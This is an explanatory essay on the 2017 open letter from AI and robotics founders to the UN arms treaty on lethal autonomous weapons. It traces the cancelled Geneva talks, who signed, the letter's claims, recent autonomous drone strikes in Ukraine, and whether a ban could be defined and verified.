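# Toby Walsh and the August 2017 Open Letter from AI Company Founders to the UN on Autonomous Weapons

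## The letter, its signatories and the cancelled UN meeting

On 21 August 2017 Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, released an open letter about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Its 116 signatories were founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. The letter was addressed to the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms treaty. A committee of those states had been due to begin its first meeting on such weapons in Geneva that day, but the meeting was cancelled for lack of money. The letter does not contain the word "ban", though headlines presented it as a call for a ban on "killer robots". Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, noted at the time that the text was "more circumspect"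 than the accompanying press release.

### Autonomous weapons, the treaty and the 2015 letter

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), an earlier appeal that Walsh helped to organise, gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. The description excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make their targeting decisions. It is not a legal definition, and Davis and Verbruggen note in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that several years of expert talks had produced no definition that states generally accept.

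The CCW is an umbrella treaty whose prohibitions and restrictions are set out in separate protocols. The five adopted so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. A new protocol needs only twenty states to accept it before it takes effect, but agreeing on its text is harder. The member states, or High Contracting Parties, of which there were 125 at the end of 2017, decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others want. Davis and Verbruggen partly blame the treaty's many deadlocks on states that exploit this rule.

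The subject had reached the UN before the AI researchers took it up. As Wareham (2017), in *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, recalled, the special rapporteur Christof Heyns presented a report on it to the Human Rights Council in May 2013. Several governments replied that this was a disarmament matter, and at the end of that year the CCW states agreed to discuss it. They held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. (Mary Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against these weapons.)

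The researchers' letter came in July 2015. It was the idea of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). He and Walsh announced it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires, with help from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on large-scale risks from new technology. By the next day, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed, according to Tegmark's notice *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The signatories argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, an arms race would follow almost inevitably. Concerned for the profession's reputation, they also wrote that most AI researchers have no wish to build AI weapons, just as most chemists have no wish to build chemical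 weapons. In the last sentence, they explicitly asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

In the press release for the second letter, Walsh credited the first with pushing the issue up the UN's agenda and helping to begin formal talks. His university wrote the release, which appears as the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). Informal talks had begun a year before the researchers signed the first letter, so any credit it deserves is for the move from informal to formal talks. The evidence that it contributed to that move is mostly that the formal talks came after it.

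### How the first meeting fell through

The treaty's member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons at the Fifth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016. The group was open to all of them and chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. Russia openly opposed the idea but did not block it, so it passed by consensus. Walsh's university later wrote that 123 member nations had agreed unanimously, but 123 was the treaty's entire membership at the time, and just under ninety of those states took part in the conference.

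The GGE was to meet for ten days in 2017. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the states scheduled the first session for 24 to 28 April if the finances were in order by 1 March, and for 21 to 25 August otherwise. The second session would follow from 13 to 17 November. The plan fell through because of a rule in the same document, which, under new UN accounting practices, required the money for any meeting to be available ninety days beforehand.

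The April slot passed without a meeting. For a session opening on 21 August, the ninety-day mark fell on 23 May. On 30 May, after several warnings, the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, who was to chair the treaty's annual meeting that year, announced that the August session was cancelled. The United Nations timetable *CCW* (2017) lists a two-hour meeting on the treaty's "financial issues" in Geneva that afternoon. *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks* (Schmitt, 2017) reports a letter of 6 June in which Rowland added that the November session would go ahead if there was enough money for it. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) wrote to Brazil's foreign minister in April, it had understood from Rowland that the November session was the one at risk.

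Brazil got that letter because it was the debtor everybody named. *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017), a statement the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots issued on the day of the cancellation, put Brazil's share at 86 percent of the unpaid contributions to four humanitarian disarmament treaties, including the CCW. *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)*, a blog post on arms control from The Trench, used the UN's accounts for 31 March and arrived at 70 percent ($652,657 of $929,112). Both figures can be right if other debtors paid in April and May and Brazil did not, but the campaign's statement gives no sums to check this against. Neither percentage is for the CCW alone. On the CCW's own books at 31 March, Brazil owed $238,906 of $564,698, or 42 percent.

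Davis and Verbruggen attribute the cancellation to both unpaid dues and a new UN rule. Brazil had last paid its CCW contributions in 2010, yet the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 still took place. Under the UN's new financial management system, however, all the money for a meeting had to come in beforehand, so old debts could now prevent a meeting.

### The release in Melbourne

Walsh again used an IJCAI conference to release a letter, this time at the opening of the Melbourne meeting on 21 August, the day diplomats had been due to meet in Geneva. The conference drew around 2,000 researchers, and Walsh sat on its committee. Some American pages date the letter 20 August because Melbourne is most of a day ahead. Bhandari (2017), reporting for SciDev.Net, called the letter Walsh's "brainchild", while the press release described him as "a key organiser". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer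 Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*, he collected the signatures himself. His own name is not among them, and everyone on the list signed as the founder or head of a company.

In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Walsh gave two reasons for writing a second letter. He wanted to show that the companies putting AI and robots into people's lives shared the worries of the academics who had signed in 2015, and he wanted to give the talks at the UN more impetus. He also said the public ought to know that the issue had stalled "for the want of a few hundred thousand dollars", and that people should be angry that the UN lacked such a "pathetically small amount of money". The accounts confirm that the sum was small, showing that states owed the CCW less than $600,000 in total at the end of March.

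In that interview Walsh described the first talks as "postponed", but the letter correctly calls them "cancelled". The November session had been scheduled since the previous December as the GGE's second, and it became the first only because the August session was cancelled. The cancellation cut the planned talks from ten days to five. The last substantive discussion had been in April 2016.

### The text

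The letter is about 275 words long. Copies from August 2017 divide it into six paragraphs, but the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) now combines these into three.

In the letter's first paragraph, the signatories say they "feel especially responsible in raising this alarm" because others may repurpose their companies' technologies for autonomous weapons. In the second, they "warmly welcome" the decision to set up the GGE and add that many of their researchers and engineers are eager to give it technical advice.

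In the third paragraph, the founders commend Gill's appointment and "entreat" the states in the GGE to work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons, and avoid the technologies' "destabilizing effects". They do not propose any particular means.

The signatories complain that the meeting was cancelled because "a small number of states", which they don't name, had failed to pay their contributions to the UN. "To the UN" is slightly imprecise, because the debts were for the treaty's own meetings, which the UN administers. The signatories urge the treaty's member states to double their efforts in November.

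The passage that nearly every news report quoted does not appear until the fifth paragraph. It refers to the "third revolution in warfare", weapons of terror and a Pandora's box that will be hard to close. The sixth paragraph is a single sentence in which the signatories "implore" the member states to "find a way to protect us all".

More than half of the letter is about the GGE: its creation, its chairman, its task and its lost meeting. This suits a letter addressed to a committee, and the tone is courteous and rather procedural, with 77 words of alarm near the end. Unlike the 2015 letter, which defined autonomous weapons in its first line, it does not define the weapons it warns about. The committee's members heard of the letter directly on 30 August, when Wareham quoted from it at length to diplomats at an informal event that Germany had convened on autonomous weapons. Wareham also told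 them that many of its signatories had signed the 2015 letter.

### Who signed

The first to sign was Ryan Gariepy, co-founder of the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics, which had previously been the only company to call formally for a ban on autonomous weapons. Walsh's university presented the letter as the first joint stance on the issue by AI and robotics companies. Besides Musk, its press release highlighted Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind; Esben Østergaard of the Danish robot maker Universal Robots; Jerome Monceaux of Aldebaran, which made the Nao and Pepper robots; and Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, well-known deep learning researchers who had founded companies.

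When the letter was released, 116 founders from 26 countries had signed it. By 25 August there were 126 signatories from 28 countries, with Latvia and New Zealand added. Both totals count people. IEEE Spectrum mistakenly reported "116 companies", although several companies had two or more founders on the list, and Schmidhuber's company, Nnaisense, had five. The Future of Life Institute's page now shows a total of 110, but that counts entries, many of which have more than one name.

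The Dutch government's site for official publications has an early copy of the list, under the heading *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. It covers the same 26 countries as the press release and has 115 names, counting one Indian founder twice, so it must be very close to the list released with the letter. About a quarter of the names are American and fifteen are British. India and Australia have nine people each, Russia three and China two. One signatory, Junyang Woon of Infinium Robotics in Singapore, describes himself as a former naval warfare operations officer.

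The letter opens with the words "As companies", but its signatories are individuals, and a founder does not always control the firm. DeepMind belonged to Google, which is not on the list. Gary Marcus signed for Geometric Intelligence, which Uber had already bought.

Two famous names on the present list are missing from the early copy, those of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, who is listed as founder of DNNResearch. Suleyman is the only DeepMind signatory in the early copy or the press release. However, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), an article on the Future of Life Institute's site dated 20 August, names Hassabis along with Suleyman. Either Hassabis signed in the last hours, too late for the list and the press release, or somebody updated the article afterwards.

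A second copy of the letter, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, includes Latvia and New Zealand, which dates it to around 25 August. It also includes Hassabis. Whoever added him inserted a new line for "Demis Hassabis & Mustafa Suleyman" without deleting the old one, so Suleyman appears twice. Hassabis was therefore almost certainly not one of the 116, though he signed within days. Hinton is missing from this copy too, so he must have signed later still.

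## The danger the letter described

In the copy on the Future of Life Institute's site, the founders' warning is five sentences long and makes six claims, none of which they argue for. Lethal autonomous weapons threaten to become a third revolution in warfare. They will allow fighting on a greater scale than ever, and at speeds beyond human comprehension. Despots and terrorists can use them against civilians, and hackers can make them misbehave. Once this "Pandora's box" is open, it will be hard to close. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a weapon might spread to every militia in the world without being especially fast.

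In the short term, Walsh told IEEE Spectrum, he worried "more about stupid AI than smart AI". He meant that armies would leave life-and-death decisions to machines that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. In the longer term, he feared the industrialisation of war, with an arms race to build machines nobody can defend against. The founders' paragraph is almost entirely about this longer-term danger.

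### A third revolution

The 2015 letter names gunpowder and nuclear arms as the first two revolutions in warfare, which the 2017 letter leaves unnamed. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), a computer scientist, an aerospace researcher and a philosopher, attacked this comparison in *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”*, which goes through the 2015 letter almost line by line and mentions the 2017 one only in passing. They argued that gunpowder and the atomic bomb each hugely increased firepower, but that autonomy does not, because a drone that picks its own target carries the same charge as one with a pilot. They argued that autonomy instead increases the distance between soldier and target, so the bow or the musket would be a better comparison.

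Elsewhere in the same paper, though, they describe a change that has little to do with distance. For centuries soldiers have aimed at particular targets, and a drone pilot still does, just as an archer did, however far away the target is. With an autonomous weapon, somebody writes a description in advance and the machine attacks whatever fits it. This seems a better argument for the word "revolution" than anything in either letter.

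Ganascia and colleagues also doubted the 2015 letter's claim that such weapons were feasible within years. Recognition software could already match large, distinctive objects such as tanks and radars against stored signatures, but it could not tell whether civilians were standing nearby. It also could not learn distinctions that people fail to make. If people looking at photographs can't tell child soldiers from children playing at war, a machine trained on the same photographs won't either. They thought such problems would delay the weapons, "perhaps indefinitely".

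### Scale

Suppose an army wants 10,000 drones in the air at once. If a person flies each of them, it needs 10,000 pilots. It can manage with fewer by spreading out the attack: if a flight takes half an hour and a pilot works ten hours, 500 pilots can get through 10,000 drones in a day, but there will never be more than 500 in the air. If the drones find their own targets, one commander can send all of them with one order. (Somebody still has to charge, arm and set out 10,000 drones.)

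This arithmetic is behind Stuart Russell's warning in the press release about "vast swarms of lethal microdrones", which he called new weapons of mass destruction. It is also a partial answer to the point about firepower, because one person can now release ten thousand times as much force, even though each drone is no more powerful than before.

There is a case in between, however, and it weakens the link between scale and full autonomy. Let the drones fly themselves and find candidate targets, and let a person approve each attack after looking at it for ten seconds. Ten thousand approvals come to about 28 hours of work, which 28 people could do in an hour. Nearly all the saving in labour comes from automating the flying, and taking out the final human decision adds little to it. (Whether ten seconds of attention amounts to real control is another matter.)

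Better guidance has a similar effect. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes a report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She found that AI guidance can often reduce the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Ten thousand drones would then be enough for 5,000 to 10,000 targets, up from about 1,100 to 1,250. A human operator can still choose each target.

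The radio link pushes the last human out of the decision to attack, because a person can only approve an attack over a connection, and the enemy can jam it. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) ("Even though the Russians are jamming communications") reports that Ukrainian drones with some autonomous functions can finish a mission after jamming has cut off the operator. The drone did not necessarily pick the target in such cases, since the operator may have chosen it before losing the link.

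### Speed

The founders' phrase about "timescales faster than humans can comprehend" is easiest to understand as a worry about escalation. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako, describes how this might happen. One side fields swarms that attack without approval, the other automates its defences to keep up, and each side's software then reacts to the other's too fast for anyone to stop it. Mako compares this to a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that can happen when trading programs respond to each other.

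Slow decisions can also cost lives. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval could cost more lives than letting the system fire within fractions of a second under rules set beforehand. Octopus targets other machines, and Walsh did not object to such weapons. In 2015 he wrote in The Conversation that he had "nothing against defensive weapons" such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun on warships. The 2017 letter contains no exception for defensive weapons. Such an exception would not fully settle the matter, because automated defence is one half of the spiral that Mako describes.

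### Despots, terrorists and hackers

The 2015 letter called autonomous weapons "ideal" for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a chosen ethnic group. Ganascia and colleagues saw no evidence that autonomous weapons would do this more precisely than existing drones. They added that people who wage dirty wars may not care about precision, and that this may be part of what makes such wars dirty. The founders were more cautious in 2017, leaving out "ideal" and the reference to ethnic groups. They claimed only that these "can be" weapons that despots and terrorists use on innocent people.

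That is hard to deny, but it is also true of rifles. The founders don't explain what danger is specific to autonomous weapons. One possibility is that a ruler who now depends on soldiers to fire on a crowd would no longer have to worry that they might refuse. It is less clear what terrorists would gain from autonomy. Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist in Sydney who had signed the 2015 letter, said in a comment published with the press release that people can already launch a bomb from an off-the-shelf drone.

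Ganascia and colleagues also found a tension in the 2015 letter's account of how the weapons would spread. The letter predicted both an arms race among major powers and weapons so cheap and widespread that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The critics replied that if only great powers can afford the research, poor countries and armed groups will not have the results soon. Nuclear weapons, for example, started an arms race but remained limited to a few countries. The critics did concede that civilian firms were now ahead of military ones in information technology.

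Of the letter's premises, hacking has the least support. Williams called the vulnerability of robots to hacking real, but a drone with no radio link is harder to hack in flight than a remotely piloted one. An attacker would have to corrupt its software before launch. Mako points out that armies can quickly spread software updates for autonomous systems across units, and a malicious update could presumably spread the same way. An enemy can also deceive a weapon without hacking it. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped"), the Ukrainian commentator Maksym Savanevskyi explains why jamming may be losing its effect against AI guidance and what dummy targets can do instead.

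### Whether autonomy makes a weapon unlawful

Anthony Finn, who directed a defence research institute at the University of South Australia, made a legal argument in another of the comments that accompanied the press release. He first acknowledged that autonomous weapons differ from existing "fire-and-forget" missiles, which also hit their targets without human involvement once launched, but only after a human has weighed the military advantage against the likely harm to civilians. An autonomous weapon would have to make that estimate itself, using algorithms that did not yet exist, and Finn left open whether they would ever succeed every time.

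The law, however, requires reasonableness, not perfection. According to Finn, whether a weapon is unlawful in itself depends on whether it can be directed at lawful targets under any circumstances and on the suffering it causes. Autonomy doesn't change that test. An autonomous weapon could pass if its users confined it to certain kinds of target or to a certain region. It might also reduce collateral damage, as he said fire-and-forget weapons had. Finn therefore wanted rules on when armies may use such weapons and who is responsible for violations.

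Ganascia and colleagues were less hopeful about the algorithms. They saw no obvious way to turn the two most important principles here, discrimination (telling soldiers from civilians) and proportionality (keeping harm in line with the military aim), into concrete criteria for a machine. This is compatible with Finn's conclusion, because a weapon can be lawful in an empty stretch of sea and unlawful in a city. Finn's argument counts against a blanket prohibition, but the founders never claimed that the weapons were unlawful, and an arms race in lawful weapons could still be dangerous.

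### Three readings of Pandora's box

The science writer Philip Ball objected that such weapons already existed, which would mean the founders' warning came too late to prevent them.

Walsh had met this argument two years earlier, when the philosopher Jai Galliott made it against the 2015 letter. He replied in The Conversation that earlier bans had also come after the weapons. Armies had anti-personnel mines before the Ottawa Treaty prohibited them, and China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before the UN ban of 1998. He also gave an example that supported Galliott's point, the Samsung SGR-A1 sentry robot on the border between the two Koreas, which he said could identify and kill people up to four kilometres away in its automatic mode. He argued that whether the weapons exist has no bearing on whether states should ban them. This works as a defence of a ban, but it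 does less to defend the wording of the 2017 letter, since "once developed" implies that the weapons were still to come.

How much Ball's point weakens the letter's argument depends on what "hard to close" means. If it means that nobody can undo an invention, the metaphor is correct but not very alarming, because the same is true of mines, blinding lasers and mustard gas, and states restricted all three anyway.

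It could also mean that the weapons spread after their first use until there are too many to recover. Landmines fit this fairly well. By Walsh's count, states had destroyed 46 million of them since the ban, yet James Harland of RMIT University in Melbourne noted in 2017 that mines laid more than forty years before still killed or maimed hundreds of people a year in countries such as Vietnam. By contrast, Walsh wrote in 2015 that no army was using blinding lasers on any battlefield. Ganascia and colleagues recall that chemical weapons were banned because of the horror of their use in the First World War. Some states have broken that ban since, but Walsh thinks the stigma has limited the weapons' use. These cases suggest that banning a weapon early helps a great deal, though a late ban still has some value.

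On a third reading, the obstacle is political. Each government fears being the one without the weapon, so none will stop. Mako takes this view and writes that once autonomous strikes prove effective in combat, "reversing course becomes extremely difficult". Past weapons bans are less reassuring on this reading. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all moved to leave the mine treaty in 2025 because of concerns about Russia. The ban on blinding lasers is a poor test because no army had come to rely on them, whereas drones now dominate the fighting in Ukraine.

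### Autonomous targeting in Ukraine

In early 2025, the weapons the founders had in mind were rare at the front. Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that she had written her CSIS report partly because Ukrainian soldiers complained about exaggerated articles. She said full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". The AI in use handled separate functions, such as navigation or the "last mile" of an attack after a pilot had picked the target.

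On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, cites Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. By their account, operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. Once close, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise, but it hit a wall before reaching the target. Bondar said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

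The evidence is good, but the account of the fatal drone's last seconds comes from only one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of the newspaper's report, lists the main points: the drones had cameras but no antennas, the fatal one flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals, and each wreck that reporters saw contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer. According to Ukrainian officials, the computer from the fatal drone was not encrypted, so experts could read its terrain images and the code that listed its targets. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs, but these show two other drones, and the article includes no picture of the fatal drone's wreckage.

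The phrase "fully autonomous" in the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, also needs some care, because people chose the petrol station and the machine chose only what to hit there. Its users had confined it by region and by type of target, the two limits Finn had proposed, and three bystanders still died. Neither a human nor the machine had selected them as targets. They died because the drone failed to steer round a building, which can also happen to a human pilot, and because people had sent it to a civilian site. The attack is much closer to Walsh's "stupid AI" than to industrialised war. It also fits half of what Ganascia and colleagues expected. Recognising a propane tank proved feasible within years, but nothing in the reports suggests that the drone could take account of the people around it.

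Mako discusses a June 2026 report of an earlier case that would be more striking if confirmed. According to the report, around the middle of 2024 Ukrainian forces near the town of Chasiv Yar released ten drones that cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets on their own. However, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that its forces are testing such systems in Crimea, and Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests.

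The letter's claim about scale and Russell's swarms both remain untested, since groups of six and ten are far smaller than 10,000. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites CSIS findings that swarms whose members coordinate among themselves are at an early experimental stage. The claim about speed is also untested, at least as it relates to escalation. Octopus shows that armies want reactions faster than a human's, but there is no known case of two automated forces driving each other into a wider fight.

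Reports from other wars add little evidence. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars as well as Ukraine, but a drone may still have a pilot on the ground. Activists at the UN conference of November 2026 were more careful, saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

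The founders' side has the stronger argument on cost. The computer in the Russian drones costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups. The company does not sell it in Russia, but resellers do. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that date it to March 2025, well after Western states had restricted such exports. This largely removes the tension that Ganascia and colleagues saw between an arms race and cheap weapons, because the civilian market had already paid for the expensive part. None of the documented cases involves terrorists, although price alone would no longer keep them from getting such weapons.

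The same critics wrote in 2018 that states were "not racing ahead" to deploy these weapons, and cited a 2012 Pentagon directive as a ten-year moratorium. The directive is not a moratorium. Mako describes it as rules for developing and fielding autonomous weapons, and says it requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. Since then something like a race has begun. Russia takes available AI tools, tries them in combat and expands what works, according to the CSIS study summarised in Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). Ukraine is running its own tests. Both armies jam each other's radio links and hunt each other's drone pilots, so each has a reason to want weapons that can work without a radio link or a pilot.

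## Whether the letter asked for a ban, and whether a ban could work

The letter ends with a plea to states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". In the press release from Walsh's university, which the Future of Life Institute still hosts, the founders urge the UN to "ban their use internationally", and headlines repeated that version. Conn, announcing the letter on the Institute's site, also wrote that the founders were calling for a ban. UNSW's *World's tech leaders urge UN to ban killer robots* (2017), a version for the university's own news pages, attributes the call for a ban to the founders only in its headline. In the text, they urge the UN "against opening the 'Pandora's box'".

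The first sentence of AFP's *Tech leaders warn against 'Pandora's box' of robotic weapons* (2017) describes Musk as "leading demands for a global ban". The second says, more accurately, that he signed a letter calling for "action to prevent the development" of the weapons. The Week's *Tech experts urge the U.N. to ban killer robots* kept the founders' verb, "implored", but changed the request, saying they "implored the United Nations to preemptively ban" the weapons.

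A few journalists read the letter closely. Simonite's *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical* (Wired, 2017) called the headlines in The Guardian and The Washington Post misleading, though it added that one of the organisers had suggested the letter did call for a ban. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk is worried about killer bots again* (2017) mocked the "hysterics" but erred in the other direction, reporting that Musk hoped to form a committee called the GGE, which states had formed eight months earlier.

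Headlines wrongly reported that the 2017 letter called for a ban, though Musk had supported one by signing the 2015 letter, which explicitly called for it.

### Three different requests

In 2015 the researchers asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". That request doesn't cover defensive weapons, or offensive ones that stay under meaningful human control. The researchers did not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control".

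The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots went further. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, quotes its demand in The Cipher Brief for a "comprehensive, pre-emptive prohibition" on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, with no exception for defence. Human Rights Watch (2016), a leading member of the Campaign, asked for a binding international instrument on the same terms and matching national laws.

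The founders made three requests that named results but not how to achieve them, and their wording leaves it unclear whether they wanted a ban. "Once developed" and the image of Pandora's box suggest that nobody should build these weapons. But asking to protect civilians from "misuse" implies that the weapons have a proper use, which would be an odd thing to imply if the founders wanted a total ban. The ban in the press release covers only use and matches none of the three requests.

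### Why the founders left the word out

According to Scharre, the law professor Rebecca Crootof, then at Yale, thought the nuance was "clearly intentional". That seems right, because Walsh helped to organise both letters, many people signed both, and the first ended with the word "ban", which the second doesn't use. Walsh was also still using the word himself. That November he organised a letter from Australian AI researchers to their prime minister, and his university quoted him as saying, "We need to act now to ban lethal autonomous weapons."

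Scharre went further and inferred that the signatories agreed on the danger but not on the solution. He based this on the letter's silence and names no signatory who opposed a ban, but it fits the way the letter's supporters spoke. When IEEE Spectrum asked Walsh how he hoped states would "find a way to protect us", he answered for himself, saying "I believe an international ban" was likely the best way. In the press release, Walsh, Stuart Russell and Ryan Gariepy each backed a ban in their own names. Yoshua Bengio was vaguer. He wanted the international community to handle autonomous weapons as it had handled biological, chemical and nuclear ones, but treaties ban the first two for everyone, while the main nuclear treaty lets five states keep their arsenals.

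The Campaign read the letter as support for its position. Wareham (2017), in *Intervention at Germany's informal event on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, told diplomats in Geneva on 30 August that they should view it "as supporting that earlier call" from 2015, because of the concerns it expressed and its demand for preventive action. That is reasonable for people who signed both letters, but a founder can share all those concerns and prefer another remedy. Even having signed the 2015 letter does not reliably show that someone supports a ban, since Mary-Anne Williams had signed it and then spent much of her comment on the new letter explaining what was wrong with a ban.

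Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017) described the letter more carefully than Wareham did, as a call for "diplomatic action". A later Human Rights Watch publication listed industry leaders among those who had felt compelled to call for a ban. Gariepy did call for one, but the letter he signed did not.

There may also be a more practical explanation that doesn't depend on any disagreement among the founders. One of the organisers told Scharre or his sources that the letter was partly meant to sound the alarm and spur the UN into action. Only 19 of the treaty's member states had called for a ban, and any of the others could block one. A letter that demanded a ban would have given reluctant governments an easy reason to ignore it. This is a guess about motive, and it is compatible with Scharre's. It is much clearer that, by signing, the founders agreed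 that the weapons are dangerous and that states must do something about them soon.

### Defining the weapon

Scharre thinks states must agree on which weapons count as autonomous before they can restrain or ban them. Agreement is hard because weapons have gained autonomy gradually over some seventy years. In the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'*, he compares this to cars, where features such as emergency braking take over one task at a time. He writes that the line between human and machine decisions looks clear from far away but is "fuzzy up close".

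Common definitions of autonomous weapons include many that armies already own. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) lists anti-radiation missiles (which home in on enemy radars), some anti-armour weapons, automatic point defences and many loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. A government that signed a ban on "weapons that select and attack targets" might unintentionally give up part of its arsenal.

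The ban on blinding lasers, which campaigners like to cite, had no such trouble. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, points out that it covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so an army may still use a laser for aiming even if it blinds someone by accident. Although armies had never used the prohibited weapon in combat, they knew exactly what they were giving up.

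A ban could cover a narrower category of weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) singles out weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. A ban on only these would presumably spare older missiles that follow fixed rules, but diplomats would have to agree on which software counts as AI.

Scharre would rather define the human's role than the machine's. States would agree on what a human must decide before an attack, whatever the technology, so the rule would not go out of date with each new model. By September 2017 some governments were already proposing phrases like "appropriate human judgment", though the word "appropriate" is still vague. Speaking to IEEE Spectrum, Gariepy raised the practical question of whether someone who authorises an autonomous system is authorising the release of one weapon or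 the pursuit of a target for a set length of time.

A definition may still be possible. Leeds Beckett University reports that in 2018 the United States, Russia and several others gave the lack of one as a reason for refusing to negotiate. That is a weak reason, because states usually settle definitions by negotiating.

### Checking compliance

IEEE Spectrum asked Gariepy whether a purely technological ban was realistic. He replied that he had not found any feature that makes a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous and is also "auditable in a straightforward manner by a third party". Gariepy, the first person to sign the letter, conceded this in the same week that he said the world should ban the development of these weapons.

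A ban would be hard to verify because the banned feature may be a few lines of code. Two drones can have the same camera, computer and explosive, but one waits for an operator to approve the target and the other doesn't. An inspector who opens both will find the same parts, and even one who reads the software learns only what was on the drone that day.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a weapon acted autonomously. According to Lawfare, a UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, though he acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. Ukrainian investigators learned more about the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, but only because they recovered its computer, which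 was unencrypted.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, have worked on this problem for longer than most. Their *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) starts from the fact that every arms agreement raises the fear that a violator will gain an advantage, which is why so many agreements include some means of checking. Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) avoids Gariepy's difficulty by proposing to check the attack instead of the weapon. Armies could keep secure records to help prove that a person controlled each attack by an armed uncrewed vehicle. They would not have to show that the vehicle is incapable of acting alone.

 

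These records would cover only the attacks that an army chose to log, not development or production, so they suit a ban on use better than the Campaign's wider ban. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann would therefore add routine inspections of the places where states develop, build and store remotely operated weapons, and leave the rest to national intelligence services. They expected that no state would then risk cheating for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Those benefits have since become less hypothetical in Ukraine, where jamming can cut the link between a remotely operated weapon and its operator.

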